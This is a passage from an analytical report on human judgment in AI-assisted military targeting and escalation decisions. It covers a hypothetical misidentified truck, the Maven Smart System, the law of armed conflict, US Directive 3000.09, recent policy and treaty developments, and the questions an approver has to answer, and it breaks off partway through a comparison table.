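# Human judgment and understanding in AI-assisted targeting and escalation decisions

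## How a machine detection becomes a decision to use force

Armed forces collect far more imagery, radio traffic and other sensor data than their analysts can examine, and some now use artificial intelligence (AI) to search it. The software marks objects that may be military targets, links them to other information and, in some systems, proposes a weapon to use against them. A person usually has to approve any action that follows. How much that person decides depends on how well they understand the recommendation and on how many choices other people and the software's settings have already fixed.

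A *decision support system* is software that sorts information and recommends actions to a person but does not itself release a weapon. Its raw output is often a *detection*, a machine's report that sensor data contains something of a given kind. A detection becomes a *nomination* when it goes forward as a possible target for people to consider. The *approver* is the person with authority to accept or refuse the nomination.

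Militaries describe this process as a targeting cycle. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, condenses several differing doctrines into four phases. Commanders set goals; staffs identify and list targets and choose the means of attack; forces carry out the mission; and staffs assess whether the attack worked. The phases overlap and feed back into one another. Force is used in the third phase, but the decision to use it can originate in any of the first three.

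### One detection, followed through

In a hypothetical case, a surveillance drone films a heavy truck with a long metal frame folded along its back, parked beside a farm building a few kilometres from a front line. The sensor supplies only video. But people have already made choices that matter. A commander has put rocket launchers at the top of the target list, and a planner has sent the drone over this road rather than another.

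A computer-vision model trained on labelled pictures draws a box around a truck and labels it "rocket launcher" with a confidence score of 0.87, which may not match how often the model is right. The box appears on a screen because the score is above the display threshold of 0.80. Another vehicle two fields away scored 0.76, so nobody sees it. The human decision at this step was the choice of threshold, which a technical officer made some weeks earlier with no particular truck in mind.

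During identification, a person looks at the truck itself for the first time. An imagery analyst has the detection box, an enlarged frame, older pictures of the farm and a note that radio emissions came from the area yesterday. From above, a folded launch rail can look much like the folded mast of a well-drilling rig. The analyst has to decide which of the two the truck is carrying, or whether the picture is good enough to tell. The analyst can ask for a second pass from a lower angle, but the truck may leave before then.

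Suppose the analyst settles on the label "launcher, probable" for the truck. The software turns the detection into a nomination by filling in coordinates, vehicle type and time, and it ranks the truck fourth in a queue of sixty. A targeting officer decides whether the truck belongs in the queue. Its rank matters nearly as much as that decision, because people under pressure work from the top.

An intelligence officer then checks the identification against sources the analyst did not use, and a legal adviser considers whether the attack would meet the commander's legal duties. The software gives them a map of protected sites, an estimate of how many people are in the farm building and a predicted blast area for each available munition. The reviewers have to decide whether to trust this information by asking, for example, how old the map is and whether anyone has watched the building since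 morning.

The approver then opens a one-page summary with a picture, the score, the word "launcher", two completed reviews and a recommended aircraft nine minutes away. The summary no longer includes the word "probable" or any mention of the drilling rig. The approver can accept, refuse or ask for more information, but nothing on the page suggests a more specific question to ask.

After approval, a crew releases the weapon. The machine supplies guidance and an updated position, while the crew decides whether the scene still matches what the approver accepted and breaks off the attack if it doesn't, for instance because people have come out of the building. For the damage assessment, a model compares images from before and after the strike and reports that the vehicle was destroyed, and an analyst confirms this. Blanchard and Bruun describe this last phase as a check on the attack's effectiveness.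 It does not cover whether the truck was a launcher, and unless somebody raises that question, a destroyed drilling rig is recorded as a successful strike on a launcher.

Real workflows follow much the same order. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, describes exercises in which soldiers find potential targets, identify and locate them, filter out the unlawful ones, rank the rest, assign them to firing units and fire on practice targets.

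### Decision support systems and autonomous weapons

Unlike the software in the truck case, an autonomous weapon system releases weapons itself. Once someone activates it, it identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. People decide beforehand, in general terms, what type of target it may attack, where and when, and the machine applies those decisions to particular objects. With a decision support system, a person decides whether to attack each target.

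An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something prevents it, whereas a decision support system that makes the same mistake, as Blanchard and Bruun point out, causes harm only if a person accepts the false identification and acts on it. That extra step is a safeguard, but a weaker one than it first appears, because the software has already influenced what the person sees. In the truck case, the approver made a free choice, but based it on a page that the system had largely composed. A threshold had removed one vehicle from view, a ranking had moved another up the queue, and a summary had left out the analyst's doubt.

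Whether the human step works depends on how people treat the machine's output, which they can trust too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish errors of omission, where people fail to act because no alert appeared, from errors of commission, where they act on bad advice. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's output when its accuracy warrants using it. It can persist even when people have evidence that the algorithm is more reliable than the alternatives.

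The same hardware can be either kind of system, depending on its setting. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the Patriot, a US air-defence missile system. In manual mode, the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages without the operator.

*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, applies the US Defense Department's test of whether a system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It argues that command software able to do this should count as an autonomous weapon, just as a drone does. The argument is sound, but it would not change the truck case, because software that waits for a person's approval falls outside even this wider definition, however much it influenced the decision to approve.

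### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and engineers usually describe the human role with three labels. A person is *in the loop* when the system cannot use force until that person acts. A person is *on the loop* when the system can proceed without them but they are watching and can stop it. People are *out of the loop* when the system engages a target with nobody supervising it or able to intervene. A Patriot operator is in the loop in manual mode and at most on the loop in auto-fire mode.

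These labels describe a person's position at one moment, usually when the weapon is released. They leave out the time available, the information on the screen and everything that happened earlier in the process. A supervisor on the loop with ten minutes and a clear picture may exercise more control than an approver in the loop with a few seconds. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional walk-through by a campaigning group, includes an analyst who has three minutes to review the evidence behind an algorithmic risk score, skips part of it and confirms the score. That analyst is in the loop by any definition, as is the approver in the truck case, although nobody was in the loop for the vehicle that scored 0.76.

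Official assurances that a human is involved in these decisions prove less than they seem to. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, quotes a Pentagon official as telling CNN that under department policy a human operator "has always been in the loop". That could be entirely accurate whether the operator's review is good, poor or almost nonexistent.

### The Maven Smart System

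The best-documented working example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to bring AI to military users. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, became the main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes the wider Maven programme, which includes models that recognise targets, from the Maven Smart System, the software platform that displays what those models find and much else.

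In 2024 the version of Maven at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, whose figure CSIS cites. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* lists satellite images, drone video, radar, infrared sensors, intercepted signals and location data among the inputs. On the map, yellow boxes mark potential targets and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. The system recommends which weapon to assign to which target. The user can compare the options by time to strike, distance and fuel, then order the strike from the same screen and watch the result.

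Part of the case for such a system is that the old arrangement wasted staff time. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the project, said in March 2026 that analysts had spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the same month that staff had been moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Removing that work could leave more time for judgment, but it could equally produce more targets for the same amount of judgment. Most of the published figures are about the number of targets.

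Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, came later. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that they help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and develop courses of action, and that they can find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI* relayed in October 2026 that, according to sources who spoke to the BBC, the models also helped to identify potential targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. Checking a page of prose distilled from thousands of detections differs from checking a yellow box, because an analyst has no single picture to compare it with.

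The model also changes. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reported in October 2026 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, including Claude, which had filled this role, after a dispute over limits on military use. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that month that application developers now choose from several models in use at the department. Google, OpenAI and xAI supply some of these, and others are open-weight, like Nemotron from Nvidia. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports his claim that the switch had no operational impact. An operator's sense of when the old model tended to err may not apply to its replacement.

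Use has grown quickly. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a senior official's count of about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran began. On the system's output, GZERO Media (2026) carried Manson's estimate of what language models added. The main public figures are these:

| Reported figure | Date of report | Who reported it |
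|---|---|---|
| About 20 people matched a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff | August 2024, from exercises | Probasco |
| 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour | March 2026 | Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, in Tom's Hardware |
| More than 1,000 targets every 24 hours | April 2026 | General Michael Kurilla, former head of Central Command, in Lyngaas |
| 1,000 targets a day before language models, 5,000 with them | May 2026 | Manson, in GZERO Media |
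| 13,000 targets struck in 38 days | September 2026 | Stanley, in Harper |
| Planning 1,000 strikes takes one person four hours; it once took 50 people two weeks | October 2026 | Sankar, in Stan |

These figures variously count recommendations, decisions, targets the system can process and targets actually struck. Probasco's study mentions 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets only as a rate that army leaders hoped to reach. The 13,000 strikes average about 340 a day, roughly a third of the rate on the war's first day, when the United States struck more than 1,000 targets. Manson cautioned in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the first-day total was not necessarily the result of AI.

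Sankar's numbers need the most care because they come from the vendor and have changed. In a clip that Democracy Now! broadcast in March 2026, he said that planning about 1,000 targets in the 2003 war had taken 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had now done the work for twice as many in two weeks. By October he was saying that the old way took 50 people two weeks and the new one took four hours. He may have been describing different tasks, but neither ratio is reliable enough to quote as a measurement.

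None of the figures includes an error rate. CSIS holds that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor", but it infers this from features that let people validate the machine's labels and gives no count of mistakes. Manson's reporting suggests instead that the process is so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven's introduction had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Throughput appears to have increased, though it is hard to tell by how much, and this should not be taken as evidence that accuracy has improved.

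### The same output in a crisis

A detection can lead to an *escalation decision*, a choice that could start, widen or intensify a conflict, even when no one nominates a target. Suppose two states are in a stand-off and neither has fired. The vision model that boxed the truck now returns forty boxes on a road leading out of a garrison, each labelled "rocket launcher". A language model combines these detections with intercepted radio traffic and drafts a warning that an attack within twelve hours is likely. The approver, here a theatre commander, must decide whether to raise the alert level and disperse aircraft, or wait.

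All forty detections could be correct and the attack warning still wrong, because the launchers might be leaving for an exercise. Imagery shows where the launchers are, but analysts have to infer their purpose, and looking more closely at the trucks won't confirm it. Waiting is dangerous if the attack is real. If it isn't, and the commander responds by moving aircraft, the other side's software may detect that movement and produce its own attack warning.

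## What law and policy require a person to judge

Very little law governs when a theatre commander may raise an alert level or move aircraft between friendly bases. Whoever orders an attack on a truck, by contrast, must meet conditions set by the law of armed conflict, and several of these depend on evaluations that no sensor reading can settle. National policy adds further rules, but the main US policy on autonomy in weapons does not cover most decision support systems.

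### What the law of armed conflict requires

The main text is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that about 175 states have joined. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, although the US government accepts the basic rules on distinction and proportionality as customary law that binds every state. Article 57 places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Those are people, and they include a planner who picks the munition for the truck as well as the approver. A US defence official in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* similarly placed responsibility with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

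Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".

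A vision model can help a lot with the first part. If the truck really is a rocket launcher, its nature is enough to satisfy it. Software can also help with use, for instance by matching the farm building to a week of vehicle movements. Purpose is harder, because it means what the enemy intends to do with an object later, which a model can only infer. Software is much less help with the second part. Whether destroying this launcher today brings a definite advantage depends on what the commander is trying to achieve, and on facts such as whether the crew abandoned it last week. Someone still has to judge whether a vehicle identified as a rocket launcher is a military objective under the law.

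The gap between what a model can detect and what the law requires someone to judge is wider when the target is a person. Under Article 51(3), civilians lose their protection only for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities, and Article 41 protects fighters who have surrendered or whose wounds have put them out of action. A model can detect that a man is carrying a rifle, or that his phone was near a launch site on Tuesday. Someone must interpret his conduct to judge whether he is fighting, guarding sheep or trying to surrender, and the answer can change before the database is updated.

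When the answer is uncertain, Article 50(1) requires an attacker to treat the person as a civilian. Article 52(3) sets a similar presumption for objects, but only for those normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. The truck is an awkward case for this rule. If it is a drilling rig the presumption applies, and if it is a launcher it doesn't, but which of the two it is happens to be the thing in doubt. (In practice the separate duty to verify targets covers the truck anyway, so an attacker gains little from the loophole.)

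The Protocol does not specify how much doubt is enough to presume that a person is a civilian. When ratifying the Protocol, Britain declared that Article 50(1) applies only to substantial doubt that remains after an assessment of the available information, and that the article does not override a commander's duty to protect troops. The Pentagon long denied that customary international law contained this presumption. In July 2023 it revised its Law of War Manual, which now directs commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

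The doubt that matters in law is the doubt a person has after weighing all the available information, including the radio emissions and the resemblance to a drilling rig. A confidence score of 0.87 describes one model's output, so it can inform that person's decision but can't replace it. The display threshold of 0.80 has no legal standing. But if analysts come to treat whatever appears on the screen as a confirmed identification, the technical officer who chose the threshold has in effect set the level of doubt at which the force will attack.

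Suppose the truck is a launcher and a family lives in the farmhouse. Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", and Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to apply that test. Software can estimate how many people are in the building, what each munition would do to its walls, and perhaps how many rockets the launcher could fire before nightfall. But "excessive" calls for a comparison between civilian harm and military advantage, which have no common unit, and none of these estimates establishes how much harm a given advantage would justify. Some forces require a more senior officer to decide when expected civilian deaths exceed a set number, but this at best determines who makes the comparison.

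In its 2003 *Galić* judgment, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set the standard as whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, "making reasonable use of the information available to him or her", could have expected excessive casualties. That wording bears on the use of one-page summaries. The approver's page omitted the analyst's label "launcher, probable", but the label was in the system, and a prosecutor might reasonably ask why nobody opened the fuller record.

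Decision-support software can probably help most with the precautions in Article 57. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, and give effective warning where circumstances permit. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. They must call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Software can lay out the options, such as a smaller munition or a second pass from a lower angle. A person then has to judge what is feasible, which several states define as practicable in all the circumstances, both humanitarian and military. For example, waiting ten minutes for a better picture carries little risk if a launcher's crew is asleep, but people may die if the crew is about to fire.

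Faster tools may also raise the standard of care, which complicates the usual argument for speed. If software saves a staff several hours, another look at the truck may become practicable when it was not before, and the law then requires it. This seems to follow from the word "feasible" in Article 57, though no international court appears to have applied the article to a system of this kind.

None of these articles states that a person must look at each target. A single attack can include several objects, and a commander may assess an area, a time window and a class of target in advance, as people have long done with automatic air defences. The requirement for a person to review every nominated target is inferred from the kind of evaluation the rules require. That inference is strong for a truck beside a farmhouse but much weaker for an incoming missile. States that want an explicit requirement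 have had to write it into policy or argue for a new treaty.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced it in January 2023. Its central provision requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

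This requirement is looser than it sounds. It covers how weapons are designed, so a weapon can comply by allowing for human judgment even if nobody exercises it. A separate clause requires the services to certify that operators have been trained to exercise that judgment. "The use of force" could mean the decision to activate a weapon in a given area, with no separate decision about each target. The glossary defines technical terms such as "state transition matrix" but not "appropriate" or "judgment". The flexibility is deliberate. In a paper for UN talks in August 2018, the US government argued that no fixed level of human judgment suits every weapon, setting and function.

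The directive also does not contain the words "in the loop", though officials cite it for the assurance that a person is in the loop, as one did to NOTUS. The directive sets out a procedure for approving autonomous weapons. Most of these need the consent of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Some supervised defences, such as those that protect a base against incoming projectiles, are exempt. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since legislated on notification of such waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws.

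The rules on the operator's interface are more specific. Their stated purpose is to let operators make "informed and appropriate decisions regarding the engagement of targets". The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by showing which actions fall to them and which to the system. It must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements concern the machine's status and operation. An operator could know exactly what mode a weapon is in and still have no idea why the software mistook a drilling rig for a launcher, or how often it makes that mistake. Another clause comes closer to requiring that understanding, because it calls for technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain, but those personnel may be engineers who worked at a test range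 a year earlier rather than the operators using the weapon.

The directive's definition of error has a similar limit. The directive aims to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. A missile that veers into a school is plainly an unintended engagement. The drilling rig case is less clear, because the approver intended to hit that truck but was wrong about what it was.

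The directive's most important limit for decision support is in its list of exclusions. Paragraph 1.1.b(7) excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", so on an ordinary reading the directive does not cover decision support software. Another line excludes unarmed platforms, which would include a surveillance drone. The directive's provisions on judgment, interfaces and testing would then not apply to the screens the analyst, the targeting officer and the approver used in dealing with the truck.

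The boundary between semi-autonomous weapons and decision support systems is blurred. The glossary counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it uses autonomy to identify potential targets, cue them to operators or prioritise them, provided that an operator still selects the target. Decision support systems perform the same functions. The directive covers these functions if they are built into a missile battery's console, but probably not if they run on a separate server that passes coordinates to the same battery.

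The CSIS proposal to treat command software as a weapon system would remove the anomaly. The Pentagon's standard definition of a weapon system gives the proposal some support because it includes "all related equipment". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours an update over an overhaul but also treats the lack of an agreed meaning of "autonomous weapons" as a critical gap. Even after reclassification, Maven could come under the directive without review by the three officials, because weapons that are only semi-autonomous are exempt from senior review.

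Decision support remains subject to the law of war, to rules of engagement and to the department's 2020 AI ethical principles, one of which requires personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A 2021 memo added six tenets for responsible AI. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on how ten AI projects were applying them. Some of the ten identify targets or support tactical decisions. WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) recounts that officials on four projects said their requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The division that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects out of more than 300, some at an early stage,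 are too few to measure compliance across the department. But Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, also pointed out that the tenets are in a memo rather than a department instruction, and this applies to every project.

### The update that was due in September 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a memorandum on AI in national security that President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year. In mid-August *DoW Directives*, the official list from the Department of War (the Defense Department's secondary name since September 2025), still showed the January 2023 version. No updated text appears to have been published since. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued an update without publishing it. Until an updated text is public,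 the 2023 wording is the one to work from.

The memorandum requires the update to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and to fit a wider policy of accelerating AI use. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, but it does not use the phrase "human judgment". Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried because he trusts the military to put reliability first. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, feared that the department would change policy before thinking through the consequences.

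Another clause of NSPM-11 may matter more to decision support: it rescinds National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed in October 2024, and its associated guidance. That guidance barred agencies from using AI to estimate collateral damage, or to identify the presence of non-combatants before a strike, without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people who were accountable for the estimates. Few US rules dealt so directly with the information that reaches an approver. NSPM-11 orders a new governance policy for AI in national security systems but contains no equivalent rule. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, criticizes NSPM-11 on broader grounds, describing its assurances on constitutional rights and civil liberties as lip service.

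### Judgment or control

Campaigners and many governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". The British group Article 36, named after the Protocol's article on reviewing new weapons, introduced it to the debate in 2013, and the Stop Killer Robots coalition adopted it. Supporters generally mean that a person should understand how the weapon works and where it will operate, and be able to predict its effects and intervene. They want a treaty to require this, partly to preserve accountability. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, also warns of unlawful killings and algorithmic bias.

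The US government prefers the term "judgment" to "control", and its 2018 paper gave a good reason. The paper argued that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon yet exercise little or no judgment, if they only pressed a button by reflex to approve the strikes the system recommended. Such reflexive approval is the main danger of decision support, and the directive's wording does not rule it out, because a system can allow operators to exercise judgment even if they never do. "Control" also has a weakness, because an approver who can stop a strike at any moment may lack information that would give them a reason to.

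Working drafts from the UN's group of governmental experts used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and linked it to practical limits, such as restrictions on the types of target and on the duration and area of an operation. Supporters of a treaty got the word "control" and the United States got "judgement", while "context-appropriate" reflects the US objection to a single fixed standard. Britain's national policy uses "context-appropriate human involvement", which is weaker because almost any role counts as involvement. The Cove, an Australian Army website, identifies three policy formulations among Australia's coalition partners and others, all based on the same law. Officers in one multinational headquarters could therefore review the same target nomination under different national standards.

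The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023, comes closest to addressing the approver's problem. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but it is a political commitment and is not legally binding. It applies to military AI generally, not only to weapons. Among other things, it calls on states to train the people who use or approve these systems to understand their capabilities and limits, make "context-informed judgments" and guard against automation bias.

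The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. The convention's members held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Human Rights Watch and its partners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, starting from the "elements for an instrument" in the group's final report. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports that 98 states backed a binding text partway through the conference. But the convention works by consensus, and the conference ended early on 21 November without agreeing to the negotiating mandate. Instead, the experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form.

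Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and pointed to the 163 states that had supported negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest.

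Even a strong protocol might not affect the truck case, because the talks concern autonomous weapons and not decision support.

### The Senate's clause on planning attacks

The pending US *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) is the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence authorisation act. According to NOTUS, it would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without the "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". Planning presumably includes the staff work in which software nominates and ranks targets, so the clause would extend the directive's standard to systems that the directive leaves out. The standard would remain vague, because the bill does not set out what that judgment would look like.

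Other provisions are more concrete. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a framework under which the department would have to "ensure" that personnel exercise appropriate judgment, whereas the directive requires only that weapons allow it. The systems it covers would have to permit human supervision and intervention and keep records of target selection data and logic. The department would also maintain a repository of failures and near misses. The record-keeping rule may be the most useful, because it might let an investigator find out how the word "probable" disappeared between the analyst's screen and the approver's.

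Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology could be outdated within six months. That is a fair reason to keep technical detail out of a statute, but a weaker reason not to require record-keeping. Horowitz saw an opportunity for Congress to write the central role of human decision-making into law.

The clause is not yet law. The committee reported the bill on 15 June, but on 14 July the Senate rejected a motion to move towards debate, 50 to 46. The House passed its own version by four votes on 22 July. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing, said on 17 November that committee staff were negotiating a compromise and that both bills would expire if Congress did not finish by 3 January 2027. In early December Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* still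 treated the bill's support for a new autonomous warfare command as uncertain. The law firm's examples of unresolved differences include the command but not the planning clause, so they give little indication of the clause's chances. If the bills expire, work will restart in a Senate committee that Jack Reed of Rhode Island is in line to chair. Most of the current AI language follows a bill that he introduced with Chris Coons of Delaware.

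### The Anthropic dispute

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over whether a supplier may itself set such limits. In January 2026 the Pentagon moved to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Only the weapons safeguard concerns human approval. In February and March the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

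Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets without a person, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary. Pentagon officials replied that they did not want to build weapons that operate without human involvement, but objected to a private company deciding which lawful missions the armed forces could carry out. NSPM-11 later turned that objection into policy. It requires contracts or other means to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade a system that forces depend on, and it directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

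The Pentagon's concern about dependence is reasonable, since a commander cannot plan around a supplier who might withdraw a tool mid-operation. But "any lawful use" does not guarantee that a person approves each attack, because the law of armed conflict does not require it and Directive 3000.09 permits fully autonomous weapons that have passed review. On that narrow point, Anthropic's safeguard added a protection that US law and policy lack.

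A more basic objection to both sides' positions is that a human's presence is too weak a safeguard. Anthropic's restriction covered weapons that operate with no person involved, so the company's models could still help find and prioritise targets as long as someone approved the result. NOTUS notes that Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate the 1,000 attacks of the Iran war's first day, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people were working in parallel, so the figure is not the time anyone spent on a decision, but neither Anthropic's condition nor the Pentagon's assurance set a minimum time. The operator in the 2018 US paper who approves strikes by reflex would satisfy both.

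Defenders of the human requirement can answer that it gives someone the chance to refuse and keeps a person accountable for the decision. The requirement is also easier to write into a contract. A supplier can specify that its model must not fire unattended, but it has almost no way to check whether an approver on a classified network had the time and information to disagree.

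## What an approver must understand, and how much review each decision needs

An approver with an hour and every file open could still approve the strike on the drilling rig if they didn't know what to look for. They need to understand four things: the target and its surroundings, the evidence behind this particular output, the system's known limits in these conditions, and the consequences of acting or waiting. This list is a synthesis with no official standing, though each item appears in the literature on military AI. It is useful because "does the approver understand?" is too vague to test, while specific questions about each item can show how well the approver understands it.

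### Four questions for an approver

An approver must be able to say what the target is, who else is there, and when it was last observed. An approver who says "a launcher at these coordinates" has only repeated the machine's label. A better answer would be "a truck with a folded frame, possibly a launcher, beside an occupied farmhouse, last seen four minutes ago". The software seldom supplies all of that. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, points out that the outputs of decision support systems lack context that people need to interpret changing human behaviour, so somebody on the staff has to add it.

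A person may still have to decide whether to attack a target that a model has correctly identified as lawful. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, discuss what philosophers call "naked soldier" cases, in which an enemy soldier is a lawful target but is bathing or enjoying the sunshine. They take no position on whether killing him is permissible, but they doubt that anyone could train a model on every fact that might bear on the choice.

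An approver should be able to say what evidence supports the output and what evidence points the other way. For the truck, the supporting evidence is overhead drone video and radio emissions that came from the area but not necessarily from the truck. The truck also resembles a drilling rig, which kept the analyst from going further than "probable". A model with a category for launchers but none for drilling rigs may label a rig a launcher because nothing else on its list fits better.

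It also matters whether the sources are independent. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a revised US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but did not publish. The doctrine reportedly suggests that AI could quickly corroborate data by comparing it across several platforms. This would help if the platforms made separate observations, but three reports based on the same video frame are still one piece of evidence.

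Knowing the system's limits means knowing where it tends to go wrong in conditions like today's, which is more specific than knowing how accurate it is. Blanchard and Bruun warn that AI systems are prone to fail in environments their designers did not have in mind, sometimes in ways a user can barely perceive. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Greipl gives the example of a system that looks for threats in people's gait. It may flag a disabled civilian because the training data included few people who walk that way. An approver can use a short warning such as "From above, it confuses folded masts with launch rails" without any mathematics.

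Finally, what happens if the approver is wrong to act, or wrong to wait? A mistaken strike on the truck kills a drilling crew and perhaps the family in the farmhouse, while a mistaken delay may let a launcher fire. This is the most important of the four questions for the theatre commander with forty launchers on a road, because the identifications may all be correct.

### What should deepen the review

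Published rules grade some decisions by risk, but they mostly specify who decides, not how closely that person must review the decision. Directive 3000.09 exempts some supervised base defences from senior review, and some forces refer a strike to a more senior officer when expected civilian deaths exceed a set number. Current US targeting doctrine may grade decisions more finely, but outsiders can't check because the newest public edition dates from 2018, as NDTV notes. The six considerations discussed here combine law, policy and research, and any force that adopted them would have to choose its own thresholds.

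Targeting a person requires more review than targeting an object, because a person's legal status can change with their conduct. The presence of civilians nearby also requires more review, because someone has to check whether the estimated number of people in a building came from observation or from a default figure.

Every lethal strike is irreversible for the people it kills, but a decision not to strike can sometimes be reversed. A force that declines to strike a bunker today can still strike it tomorrow, whereas it may have only one chance to stop a launcher that is about to fire. When waiting does little harm, there is little excuse for a shallow review. In a crisis, a commander can recall dispersed aircraft but can't undo the other side's reaction to seeing them move.

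The force's test results are a less reliable guide in unfamiliar conditions, such as a new region, a new version of the model, or an enemy that has started to disguise its vehicles. A decision also needs more review when the evidence is weak, for example when it comes from a single source or an old picture, or when analysts disagree about it. This is true even when the confidence score is high, because the model computed the score from that same evidence.

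Time differs from the other five because a short deadline limits the review people can do without reducing the review the decision needs. If a proper check takes ten minutes and the approver has only two, that is normally a reason to refuse. The exception is a threat that will kill people in the meantime, for which the staff must do as much of the checking as possible beforehand. The source of the deadline also matters. An approaching missile sets a real deadline, but if the approver is short of time because sixty nominations are waiting, a commander could fix that by accepting fewer.

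### Three cases compared

Applied to three common situations, these considerations lead to very different arrangements.

| | Incoming missile | Fixed military site | Person nominated from behavioural data |
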